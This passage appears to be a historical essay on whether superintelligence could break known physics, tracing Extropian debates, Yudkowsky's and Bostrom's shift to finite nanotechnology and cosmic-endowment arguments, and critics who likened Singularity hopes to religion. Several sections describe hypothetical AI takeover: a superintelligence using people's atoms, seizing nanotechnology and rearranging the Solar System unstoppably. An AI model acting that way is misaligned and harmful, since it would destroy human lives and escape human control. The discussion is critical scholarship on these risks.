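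Such a theory has a cutoff energy, Λ. It can describe particles with much less energy than Λ without specifying what happens above it, because the unknown processes there can only change the measured values of constants or add corrections that typically shrink as a power of *E*/Λ, where *E* is the energy of the process being described. Chemical reactions involve about one electronvolt per atom. If new physics begins at 10^12 electronvolts and the correction is proportional to (*E*/Λ)², it changes chemistry by about one part in 10^24.

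Carroll's "Core Theory" combines the Standard Model, which covers all known particles and forces except gravity, with general relativity where gravity is weak. Experiments have tested it throughout the everyday range, which for Carroll includes biology, chemistry and technology. It leaves out black holes, neutron stars, the early universe and dark matter.

An unknown particle or force might still exist in that range. Carroll answers this possibility with crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory. If an unknown particle bounces off electrons, the same interaction allows an electron and its antiparticle to collide and produce the unknown particle and its antiparticle. Experimenters have collided electrons with their antiparticles for decades, so any particle they have missed must be too heavy for them to make, or must interact too weakly or be too rare to affect everyday matter.

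Carroll's argument, which he did not claim was a proof, assumes that quantum mechanics and relativity hold and that distant events do not affect each other directly. Because it assumes relativity, it can't serve as independent evidence for the light-speed limit. Separate experiments support these assumptions to great accuracy, and if the assumptions hold, ordinary matter is very unlikely to contain a hidden force that could power a warp drive.

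Carroll's argument does not cover strong gravity, so it does not rule out wormholes. But a superintelligence on Earth would start with everyday matter and would have to create extreme conditions or travel to them. The nearest known black hole is about 1,560 light years away, so a probe sent there to look for a way around the speed of light would take at least about 1,560 years to arrive.

Physicists who study solids and liquids had a different complaint. *Reductionism, emergence, and Sean Carroll* (2010) accepted that the basic rules are known but argued that they produce effects nobody could easily have guessed. For example, electrons in a very thin layer can together behave like particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. Carroll replied in the comments that he had repeatedly said nobody knows how the laws play out in complicated systems.

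Experimenters found that effect in 1982, before theorists had predicted it, although the equations for electrons had been known for over fifty years. Such effects are hard to predict because the calculations are so large. An exact description of 300 two-state quantum particles takes 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, which is roughly the number of bits Lloyd estimated for the whole universe. Quantum computers and approximations can avoid some of this work. Where they can't, making the material and measuring it is often the quickest way to find out what the laws imply.

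A superintelligence might therefore discover many new materials and devices without finding any new physical law, but they would still obey the existing laws. The charges in the electron layer are fractions of an electron's charge, yet the total charge of the sample never changes, and no signal crosses it faster than light.

Surprising consequences can also turn out to be new limits. Nielsen gave the example in 1998 of the proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Two groups found it in 1982, using only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. A more intelligent physicist in 1930 might have found the proof sooner, and would then have learned that such a device could not be built.

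### How long building takes

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took up the same question in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He asked what else limits progress once intelligence is abundant, and listed five constraints:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, hardware and people respond only so fast;
- the need for data;
- the complexity of some systems, including chaotic ones that even a powerful AI could not predict far ahead;
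- constraints from people, such as laws and reluctance to change habits;
- the laws of physics.

His example of missing data came from particle physics, where physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He doubted that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. He treated physical laws as absolute and said that faster-than-light travel is impossible, but he thought intelligence would gradually find ways around most other constraints.

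Within those limits he was very optimistic, and expected AI to compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), he kept his earlier description of powerful AI, including the warning that the response time of the physical world might limit it.

The history of physics supports his point about delays. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, and experimenters found it in 2012. Faster thought might have shortened the thirty years before CERN approved the collider used to find it. The fourteen years from approval to the first beams were spent mostly on digging, manufacturing and testing, which robots could speed up but not eliminate.

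People sometimes put a discovery to use much faster. Chemists in Berlin found nuclear fission in December 1938, and a team in Chicago had a working reactor four years later. The team could move quickly because uranium was already available and a reactor works at ordinary temperatures and densities. A superintelligence might move as quickly if new physics were equally accessible. If Carroll's argument is right, physicists have probably already found most of the physics that is this accessible.

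### What AI systems have found

AI systems have made original discoveries in mathematics, where no experiment is necessary. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra.

In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem about factorials that the mathematician Paul Erdős and his colleagues had left open. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, accepted the proof. People therefore don't have to trust the AI, but they still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original question.

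Theoretical physics has produced at least one comparable case. In February 2026 a group of physicists, some of whom worked for OpenAI, reported a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had generally assumed that a certain kind of gluon interaction has zero probability, but the group found that the probability is not zero when the particles' momenta are arranged in a special way. They had worked out the simplest cases by hand. GPT-5.2 then simplified their expressions and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, and another OpenAI model produced a proof. The physicists checked the formula against the standard rules that such quantities must satisfy.

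None of these results goes beyond known physics. The gluon formula is a new consequence of equations physicists have used since the 1970s, and the group could check it on paper because those equations already determine the answer. No equation that physicists already trust would determine whether a proposed exception to relativity is correct, so the AI that proposed it would have to wait for a measurement.

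## Was this a scientific claim or a religious hope?

Believers in faster-than-light travel had no measurement to support them, so critics often attributed their confidence to religion. In a March 1995 newspaper profile, McClellan called the Extropians a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" who wanted to be immortal and to travel through space and time. Twenty months later, members of the group made the same complaint about one another.

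### The "Singularity-worship" thread

On 30 November 1996, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that all costs would be effectively zero after the Singularity. The same day, in a separate exchange about the Book of Revelation, Burkhead (1996) predicted in *MORE ON THE FIGHT AGAINST ENTROPY!* that somebody would found a church explicitly to make the Apocalypse happen.

Sandberg answered Yudkowsky on 2 December with what he called his bi-monthly reaction: "I HATE THIS SILLY MEME!" He wrote that there had been far too much "singularity-worship" on the list, and that many members treated the Singularity as inevitable, easy and destined. He saw no more support for it than for the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat, and asked for a well-researched paper if one existed. He also objected to mixing forecasts about the Singularity with forecasts about repairing frozen cells. Cell repair would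 be hard, he argued, but people could estimate what it required from known science, whereas nobody could say what the Singularity required.

A few hours later Forste made "Singularity-worship" his subject line and wrote of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". Some Protestants believe that in the Rapture Christ will suddenly carry the faithful up to heaven. Forste complained that no one agreed on what the Singularity was, when it would come, or whether it would be good. These critics shared many of the hopes they were criticising. On New Year's Eve, Sandberg (1996) called himself one of the "resident conservatives" in *A new year, a new era*, but said that after a year of advances such as quantum error correction even he felt "like a singularitarian".

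Yudkowsky replied on 2 December that he understood why his view looked like "religious ecstasy" to the others, but he denied that he had taken it from the tradition of the Apocalypse. He based it on his own experience of differences between minds. He expected never to match Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and he had just repaired in fifteen minutes a program that had taken him days during a bad spell. If such small differences mattered so much, he reasoned, the gap between humans and Powers had to be enormous.

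This is an argument from evidence, though it extrapolates very far from one person's impressions. Yudkowsky's next argument was worse. He wrote that every argument against the Singularity came from a "merely human mind", but so did every argument for it. He also claimed that if he said someone was wrong, they almost certainly were. Later that night he defended this claim with Sturgeon's Law, the quip that 90 per cent of everything is crap. He reasoned that any opponent therefore had a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, but the same rule would give his own forecast only a 10 per cent chance of being right.

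### Why Powers would be ethical

Yudkowsky had also written that the question of whether the Powers would be ethical needed only the answer "of course". Pressed on this, Yudkowsky set out his reasoning on 3 December:

1. Minds act on goals, and most goals serve other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch.
2. It pays to check whether a goal is justified, since a tissue within reach makes the walk pointless.
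3. In humans the chain ends in drives that come from evolution or upbringing, which have no further justification.
4. A Power would question those too, and would search for a goal that justifies itself. He called this the Meaning of Life.
5. Such a goal would be the same for every observer, so a Power that could override its built-in goals would act ethically.

He compared the self-justifying goal to the First Cause, which theologians have long used to argue for God. Sullivan expected no answer to either question. He asked how Yudkowsky, who did not know what the Meaning of Life was, could know that a Power would be ethical after finding it. The objection is a good one, because if the self-justifying goal turned out to be as much computation as possible, a Power that adopted it would take humanity's atoms. Yudkowsky had accepted something close to this. He wrote that if human lives had no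 objective meaning then, ethically speaking, he did not care if the Powers ground people up for spare atoms, and Sullivan replied that he did care.

Yudkowsky had been more guarded in his post of 2 December. He could not rule out Powers without ethics, and he thought the outcome would depend on how far a Power could redesign itself.

On 28 December another member, Hara Ra, remarked that the thread became theology when he replaced "Powers" with "God". The substitution works because Yudkowsky derived the Powers' conduct from their definition as minds clever enough to question everything. It would fail for Clemmensen's neutron-star computer, because the time light takes to cross that computer depends on its size.

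### Ultratechnology and Apotheosis

By 2000 Yudkowsky had written rules to keep religion out of Singularitarianism. *The Singularitarian Principles* listed four principles that defined a Singularitarian. One of them, "Ultratechnology", held that the Singularity is a natural event with technological causes. A member could believe that the Singularity would set off Armageddon, but should preferably mention it no more than once and keep it out of the engineering. Anyone whose real aim was Armageddon should use the name "Armageddonist". The principle also answered part of Sandberg's complaint by ruling out destiny, since the Singularity would come only if people made it. It required better hardware for greater-than-human intelligence, so no guru could claim to have reached it through a new philosophy. Yudkowsky added that he would use a magical ritual to create an AI "in a flash" if he were convinced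 that it worked, but that history gave him no reason to expect this.

Later in the same document, Yudkowsky set out the principle of Apotheosis, his hope of endless growth for everyone. He called the prospect a "true Utopia", but nobody had to accept it. He noted that 150,000 people die every day, and wrote that he was working to end death, disease, cruelty and poverty permanently. He said that this could never be a promise, and that none of the principles were articles of faith.

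A machine that cures ageing would be a natural cause of a very long life, so here the two principles fit together. Eternal life is harder to explain, because physicists expect even the largest black holes to have evaporated after roughly 10^100 years, leaving no known large store of energy. He wrote that the universe would become unliveable within a few hundred billion years "in the absence of intelligent intervention", but never said what the intervention would be. He therefore gave no technological cause for eternal life, although Ultratechnology required one for the Singularity.

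Max More acknowledged the connection with religion more openly. In *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, he recalled that his essay of about 1990 had explicitly discussed transhumanism alongside religion, atheism and the search for meaning. He described extropy as endless improvement instead of static perfection. This goal is less like heaven, but the same shortage of energy limits it.

### Critics from outside

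The critics outside the group mostly studied what the hopes meant and whom they served. Dale Carrico, who taught aesthetic and political theory in California, called such talk "superlative". Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema*, matched three attributes of God with three transhumanist aims:

| Attribute of God | Transhumanist aim |
|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence |
| Omnipotence | "Supercapacitation", above all very long life |
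| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance |

He noted that theologians had never reconciled the three attributes. For example, a being that can do anything seems unable to know everything in advance. He thought the transhumanist aims inherited this incoherence and came from a fear of being finite. He proposed a political remedy of public health care, shared wealth and democratic control of technology.

The charge of incoherence applies to only some of the claims, since a superintelligence need not know everything and a ship that travels faster than light is not omnipotent. Yudkowsky's Power that fills the entire universe in no time comes much closer to what Carrico had in mind. Carrico took it as obvious that no technology could deliver literally unlimited powers, and did not argue the point from physics. He wrote that his critique was "not finally a critique about technology". The transhumanist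 Michael Anissimov called superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance very hard but "seemingly inevitable" if civilisation kept progressing. Carrico quoted him in *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* (2009) and objected that these were not the sort of aims anyone could achieve.

Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, replied in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009). He agreed that superlatives were nonsensical and did practical harm, but denied that transhumanism, including his own openly religious movement, depended on them.

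Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more detailed comparison in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which people feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect to enter a new one soon, in purified bodies. In the modern version, the purified body is a machine or a computer program. Geraci also argued that such promises brought robotics prestige and funding. That helps explain why serious researchers published them, but it doesn't show whether the machines are possible.

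Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, took up that question in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). One chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace*, shares its title with Amodei's essay. The chapter opens with Kurzweil's hope of recreating his dead father from fifty boxes of papers, DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew him. Becker then quotes Vinge's afterword to a 1986 novel, where Vinge contrasted the religious excitement around the year 2000 with the "objective evidence" for a technological singularity.

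Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of milestones in evolution and technology that arrive at ever shorter intervals. Becker points out that the chart shows a countdown to the present, not an exponential trend. Suppose somebody picks milestones from 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago. Each gap is nine-tenths of the time remaining until today, so the points form a straight line on logarithmic scales, and progress appears to become infinitely fast today. Because people remember recent inventions in more detail than old ones, someone drawing such a chart in 1900 might have found a countdown to 1900.

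Becker argues elsewhere in the book that exponential trends end when they reach physical limits, just as transistors must stop shrinking as they near the size of atoms. He is the only one of these outside critics who uses physics to argue that the forecasts are false, though his main targets are Kurzweil's trends and plans for space colonies. The detailed physical case against faster-than-light travel and infinite computing came from participants in the Extropians' own debates, especially Sandberg, Clark and Naam.

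### What a resemblance can show

Yudkowsky gave his fullest reply to the comparison with religion in January 2002. James Hughes, a sociologist and himself a transhumanist, had called the Singularity a "techno-Rapture" for "secular, alienated, relatively powerless, techno-enthusiasts". Yudkowsky answered that people had believed in winged angels long before the Wright brothers flew, and that this had not stopped aeroplanes from flying. He argued that believers in the Singularity gave technical reasons, and that a critic had to show those reasons failed before explaining the belief by religious fervour. Hughes (2012) later described transhumanism more kindly, as a modern form of Enlightenment techno-utopianism.

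This is logically right. A reader signing as "Utilitarian" made the same point in a comment on Carrico's post *The Superlative Summary* (2007). People take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics from the same wish to get well, so the wish isn't evidence of which one works. The reader agreed with Carrico that literal immortality was radically unlikely, but thought that "analysis of substance" was unavoidable.

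The resemblance to religious hope still matters when someone cites the believers as evidence. Suppose that 80 in 100 people who long for immortality would come to believe in it whether or not it is possible. Their belief is then equally likely in either case, so it isn't evidence that immortality is possible. That leaves the technical arguments, which are stronger for some claims than for others. Human brains show that matter can think, which makes a better thinking machine plausible. There is no comparable evidence for a wormhole that people can travel through.

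Another commenter, "jimf", replied that nobody inside the movement was analysing the substance impartially, "because of the cultism". As he remembered it, a contributor to SL4 confessed in 2004 to almost destroying the world the previous Christmas by trying to write an AI, and nobody on the list found this outrageous. Utilitarian agreed that the chance of such an accident was close to zero, but pointed out that the movement had no single guru and that its leading figures often criticised one another.

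### Would anything have changed their minds?

A believer with a scientific claim should be able to say what would count against it, and some could. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and it happened in 1997. According to Becker, he said in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, which did not happen. Tipler's scheme for endless computation was also testable, because it required a universe that would collapse.

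Yudkowsky offered no such test for his claims about light speed and infinite computing power. His Continuing Challenge demanded a mathematically unbreakable limit, which no measurement could have supplied. In the *Principles*, he admitted that no outcome he could think of for an intelligent species, from complete success to complete failure, was consistent with the lack of any sign of others in the sky. He concluded that something mysterious happens to every species, but still thought that humanity should create the Singularity as fast as possible.

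These writers varied in how readily they revised their claims. Sandberg took the accelerating expansion of the universe seriously within two years of its discovery. Tipler kept his theory and argued that future life would stop the acceleration by annihilating ordinary matter. Yudkowsky changed his mind about ethics sooner than about physics. By April 2001 he described himself as no longer certain that superintelligence would be super-ethical. He still thought it probably would be, but no longer knew whether that would mean kindness to humans. His own work on how to design a friendly AI had changed his mind. In the same document he still listed "spacetime engineering" among the machinery of the Singularity, and he rejected many of his early views only later.

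Dissent had more effect on practical questions. In the worship thread, James Rogers called the Singularity an excuse for doing nothing. Peter McCluskey thought it was one of the strongest possible motives, because one person might decide whether the future was friendly. Sandberg guessed that it would make 95 per cent of people passive. McCluskey admitted that it made him more complacent about research into freezing the dead. Leitl replied that the harm was already done, because the Singularity was not certain and might be delayed indefinitely.

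Eight months later, Yudkowsky (1997) conceded the point in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*. He told the list that a professor breeding more efficient chickens had read "Staring into the Singularity", liked it, and wondered whether to retire, since his work would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky talked him out of it by arguing that better chickens would feed more people on the way to the Singularity. He then asked the list how to present the idea without causing the same mistake. He credited Sandberg with warning that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity", although Sandberg's post of 2 December does not contain those words.

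He made no comparable concession on the speed of light in 1996 or 1997, despite objections from Clark, Naam and Sandberg. His restricted list of 1999 banned futuristic debate, so it was not a place to raise them again.

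## What replaced the claim in later arguments about advanced AI, and why?

Yudkowsky dropped faster-than-light travel and infinite computing from his main arguments about AI some years before he disowned his early writing. By 2001 he was basing those arguments on molecular manufacturing and the matter in the Solar System. In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many lives the nearby galaxies could support. Both men's arguments still involved enormous changes, but within the limits set by the speed of light and the conservation of energy.

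### Molecular factories

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked how to design a self-improving machine that would stay benevolent however powerful it became. In his default scenario, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and then develops nanotechnology as fast as materials allow. He thought this would give it "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

The route he described began with proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into molecular machines. In 2001 nobody could reliably predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence. An AI that solved this problem, he argued, could design useful proteins, order the matching DNA from one commercial laboratory, and have another use it to make the proteins. He thought that solving protein folding would be enough to get nanotechnology. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most protein shapes accurately, but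 no molecular factories followed, and designing one takes more than predicting shapes. Some critics were also wrong, because they had doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without enormous computers.

Yudkowsky assumed nanotechnology partly as a precaution. He wrote that someone forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume few drivers, but the bridge's engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The designer of a benevolent AI should likewise assume that the AI will be very powerful. He called nanotechnology and very fast thought lower bounds on what might follow the Singularity, and said that nobody could state upper bounds. His argument no longer depended on a superintelligence getting around known physical laws, though he had not accepted that those laws would limit it.

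Later arguments also treated resources as finite. In one scenario, a superintelligence acts as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System and offers each of six billion people an equal share. Including the Sun, each share would be about 3 × 10^20 kilograms, a third of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. Yudkowsky worried that people who could copy themselves would quickly become poor. He suggested that anyone creating a new person should first hand over enough matter and energy to support them, perhaps until "the mining probes get back from Alpha Centauri". He still wondered whether new computing power might be so plentiful that nobody would need the rule.

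Yudkowsky (2008) developed the argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He noted that the fastest nerve signals travel at about 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses more than a million times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. He concluded that it is physically possible for a machine the size of a brain to think a million times faster than a brain, even without reversible or quantum computing. Yudkowsky was using a thermodynamic limit to show how much room for growth remained, whereas Sandberg had used such limits to show where growth must end.

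At that speed, the machine would do about 19,500 years of thinking in a week. He guessed that a week might also be enough to go from solving protein folding to manufacturing at the molecular scale, with deliveries by courier. The AI could then rearrange the Solar System, and nobody could stop it.

He still wrote of an AI with "magic", meaning methods that people could understand no better than a wolf understands a gun. But he now used unlimited power as a hypothetical test of an AI's design. He argued that if an AI would hurt people when given magical powers, its design was wrong even if it never got them. He also cited the speed of light and the gravitational constant as things that no human decision can change.

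Later that year Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, in posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours, and probably to get nanotechnology by ordering custom proteins over the internet. Hanson also expected growth to speed up, with the world economy doubling every month or so, but he thought many firms would share the gains by trading and copying one another's ideas. Eleven years after the argument with Naam over light speed, the dispute had shifted to how quickly proteins could be delivered and how quickly ideas would spread between firms.

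### What Yudkowsky said he had got wrong

In September 2008 Yudkowsky also began a series of blog posts about his early mistakes. LessWrong (2008), the site that now hosts them, dates the first five to 15–19 September. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* lists eleven posts and places the change of mind they describe between about 2000 and 2003.

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky recalled reading, at the age of nine, the science writer Jerry Pournelle's reply to people who warned that the Earth was running out of resources. He grew up thinking of technology's defenders as the good side. Another post revisits his earlier belief that Powers would be ethical. He later came to see a superintelligence as a process that steers the world towards whatever goal it has, even if people would not call that goal good. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recognised that his early plan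 to build such a machine as fast as possible could have killed everyone.

None of the eleven posts is about the speed of light or infinite computing. In his clearest disavowal, he asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he did not share.

A 2016 interview is a better record of Yudkowsky's later view of physics. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked him about immortality, and he answered that literal immortality seemed hard. He said that living much more than a few trillion years would require cosmologists to be wrong about the fate of the expanding universe. Living more than a googolplex of years, or 10^(10^100), would require the current understanding of the basic character of physical law to be wrong.

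Yudkowsky argued that a computer with finite memory eventually repeats itself, and that it would need about 3 × 10^100 bits to go through a googolplex of different states, far more than Lloyd's estimate for the universe. He added that new universes would not help enough, even if people could make them. In 2000 he had given no physical mechanism for endless growth, but by 2016 he was explaining which parts of physics would have to be wrong for it to be possible.

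### The cosmic endowment

Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) gave a finite replacement for unlimited resources. He considered the local supercluster, a group of galaxies that contains about 10^13 stars. Following Robert Bradbury, the list member who had proposed a "Use of Magic Physics" warning, he assumed that computers around a star could perform 10^42 operations a second. He also assumed that simulating a human brain takes 10^17. The number of people who could live as computer simulations at any one time is then

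10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

Nick Bostrom estimated that each century of delay in settling our local supercluster would lose 10^38 potential lives, counting simulated people and assuming that a life lasts a century. For readers who doubted that a simulation could be a person, he also gave an estimate based on ten billion biological humans per star, which comes to 10^23 lives a century.

The estimate does not need new physics. A star like the Sun gives out about 4 × 10^26 watts, which leaves 4 × 10^−16 joules for each of the 10^42 operations per second. That is about 130,000 times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit at room temperature. The ships can also be slow, because leaving a century later delays arrival at every star by a century, whatever the speed.

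Bostrom concluded from these enormous numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than haste. The resources will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes less than 1 per cent of them, while extinction wastes them all. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a reference page on a site about doing good effectively, notes that people now usually use the phrase for the loss from failed expansion, although Bostrom's essay defined it as the loss from delay.

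In "Eternity in Six Hours" (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how such an expansion might start. Machines would take Mercury apart and use the material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. The collectors would power launchers that fire self-copying probes at other galaxies. The launches would use about six hours of the Sun's energy output.

A rough check supports this figure. A 30-gram probe at 99 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 1.6 × 10^16 joules. The Sun gives out about 8 × 10^30 joules in six hours, enough for 5 × 10^14 such probes. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that probes at that speed could reach about four billion galaxies, so there would be enough energy for more than 100,000 probes per galaxy, to cover losses and the fuel for slowing down. At half the speed of light, probes could reach about 116 million galaxies. Nobody has built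 a self-copying probe, and a 30-gram one would need very advanced engineering, but bacteria show that tiny machines can copy themselves.

Bostrom used similar figures for the cosmic endowment in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The calculation goes as follows:

1. Probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light can reach about 2 × 10^20 stars before the expansion of the universe carries the rest out of reach.
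2. A star like the Sun gives out 4 × 10^26 watts. At Landauer's minimum of 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, that allows about 10^47 operations a second.
3. All the stars together allow about 10^67 operations a second.
4. A typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds, so the total is at least 10^85 operations.
5. A brain that performs 10^17 operations a second for a century needs about 3 × 10^26 operations, so the endowment could support at least 10^58 lives.

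This estimate depends on the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe, which Bostrom cited as reasons why the number of reachable stars is close to an upper limit. The energy figure is also consistent with known physics. In 10^18 seconds, a star as bright as the Sun would give out 4 × 10^44 joules, or about 0.2 per cent of the energy in the Sun's mass, which is less than the 0.7 per cent released by fusing hydrogen into helium.

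Some of the simplifications raise the estimate, since most stars are dimmer than the Sun and useful operations often erase more than one bit. Others lower it, because reversible computing or colder machines could do far more computation with the same energy. Bostrom still got about 10^35 lives when he counted only biological humans on habitable planets. Other civilisations might already occupy some of the stars, and it is unknown whether computers can be conscious, but neither question depends on new physics.

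### Why did the argument change?

The best-documented reason is that known physics was enough to make the argument. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky wrote that he usually used nanotechnology as his example because researchers had analysed in detail what looked like attainable lower bounds on what it could do, and those were "sufficient to carry the point". He wrote this two decades after the change, but he had used the same language of lower bounds in 2001.

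The short form of Yudkowsky's case needs little exotic physics. Caplan (2016), an economist, answered the premises that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny: that an AI can combine high intelligence with any goal, that an AI may harm people without hating them because it can use their atoms, and that AIs may become far more capable very quickly. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

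The premise about atoms is more convincing if resources are finite. In 1998, Yudkowsky thought that superintelligences with unlimited power would probably leave people's atoms alone, so keeping his old claims about infinite resources would have weakened the later warning.

Yudkowsky also shifted from promoting the Singularity to warning about it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he had called AI the best way to create the Singularity and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. Later he treated AI itself as the main danger. If a warning depends on wormholes, anyone who rejects them can also reject the warning, so more modest assumptions make it stronger. Bostrom (2009) likewise traced the gravest risks of the century to technologies that people already expected, including molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent machines.

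But the change of aim came too late to have started the change in physical assumptions. In 2001 Yudkowsky was already relying on nanotechnology, yet he saw no good reason why a friendly AI should not "race at maximum speed to superintelligence". The new aim may have made him more careful about physics afterwards, though this is an inference.

Academic readers may also have encouraged caution. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the Oxford chapter, began with the AI field's record of making huge promises and failing to keep them, and wrote that AI researchers thought it "daring enough to openly discuss human-level AI".

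Writing for an academic audience, Muehlhauser (2012) defined intelligence as the power to achieve goals divided by the resources used, which assumes that resources are limited. The influence of academic readers is plausible but undocumented. No known letter or review shows an editor asking anyone to remove faster-than-light travel, and Yudkowsky published the 2001 document through his own institute.

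The discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating was bad news for hopes of unlimited resources, and it clearly affected some writers. Sandberg and Bostrom both responded to it, and Bostrom built it into his estimate of the endowment. The timing makes a similar influence on Yudkowsky less likely. In 2001, three years after the discovery, he still mentioned living until "the Big Crunch", a collapse that acceleration makes unlikely. By 2016 he accepted the cosmologists' forecast, but no document shows that this changed his argument about AI.

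Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, summarises the newer argument, which is based on machine learning. Developers train AI systems instead of programming each behaviour, so they cannot fully specify the goals a system ends up with. This gave researchers plenty to study that did not involve wormholes. But deep learning took over the field only after 2012, when the arguments from nanotechnology and the cosmic endowment already existed. Its rise therefore can't explain why Yudkowsky dropped the old claims, though it may explain why few people returned to them.

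### Unknown techniques and rapid growth

The argument from human ignorance survives in a weaker form. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, argue that a superintelligence would probably defeat humanity by methods nobody can foresee. It might exploit undiscovered facts, especially in fields people understand poorly, such as the workings of the brain.

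Yudkowsky has illustrated the idea with an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design and still not see why cold air comes out, because nobody then knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. But the machine breaks no physical limit, since it uses energy to pump heat from one place to another.

This makes the claim easier to defend than the Continuing Challenge. Yudkowsky and Soares need only one useful discovery somewhere in biology, psychology or engineering to be right about unknown techniques, while Yudkowsky's claim about faster-than-light travel required a usable exception to a particular, well-tested law. But ignorance alone does not show that a decisive technique exists, or that an AI would find it before people could respond. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would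 succeed in overthrowing humanity.

The book's story also uses a familiar technology, self-replicating nanotechnology. In a blog post named after the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson described a passage where an AI releases this nanotechnology and it consumes the Earth's surface in hours or days. He felt that "there must be practical bottlenecks" that the book had not fully considered. One of his readers went further and complained that every such scenario reduces to an AI indistinguishable from magic.

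Bacteria already copy themselves, some in about twenty minutes, so the reader's complaint is too strong. Aaronson's doubt about speed has better support. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how much heat replicators would release while consuming the living things on Earth. Replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need about twenty months. Faster ones would produce more heat and be easier to detect, although an AI that did not need a habitable planet might accept both.

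In 1998, Nielsen judged faster-than-light signals very probably impossible, even for a dominant AI. He now worries about what known and discoverable physics might allow. In *ASI existential risk*, he argued that the basic danger is the raw power superintelligence would give to whoever uses it. It could make dangerous technologies easier to create even if every AI stayed under human control. He therefore thought that people who find a rogue AI implausible have dismissed the wider risk too quickly.

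MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) take a similar approach in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect that once AI can replace human researchers, decades of technological progress will happen in years. The benefits might include enough wealth to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. The dangers they list include drone swarms, nanotechnology and "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated".

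In "The Industrial Explosion" (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated how quickly industry might grow. They expected AI first to direct human workers and then to run factories where robots build more robots. They thought such factories could double in number about once a year with present physical technology. Nanotechnology might later shorten the doubling time.

At one doubling a year, energy limits would still arrive within a lifetime. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. Thirteen doublings would bring that close to the total sunlight reaching the Earth, and 44 would bring it close to the Sun's total output. After that, growth could continue only as fast as ships reached other stars, and the cubic limit on expansion would apply.

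Amodei suggested slower growth, repeating in "The Adolescence of Technology" that AI might allow the economy to grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year. At 20 per cent, it would double in just under four years. These forecasts differ on factories, regulation and the pace of research, and any of them could be wrong, but all describe growth that known physics permits.

### Small chances of infinite value

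Accepting a finite forecast does not completely remove infinity from the argument. Physicists are not certain that the universe allows only a finite amount of computing. Someone who gives the unlimited version even a tiny probability, *p*, and measures value by the number of good lives, gets an expected value of

p × ∞ = ∞

This is larger than any chance of 10^58 lives, even if *p* is one in 10^100. A superintelligence that reasoned this way might ignore the cosmic endowment and use all its resources to search for a flaw in thermodynamics.

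Bostrom called this the fanaticism problem in his paper "Infinite Ethics". He also described a problem that arises if the universe already contains infinitely many good and bad lives. Adding a million good lives then leaves both totals infinite, so the addition does not count as an improvement under a rule that compares totals. He examined several repairs, such as ignoring very small probabilities or counting only the difference an action makes, and found that each had serious drawbacks.

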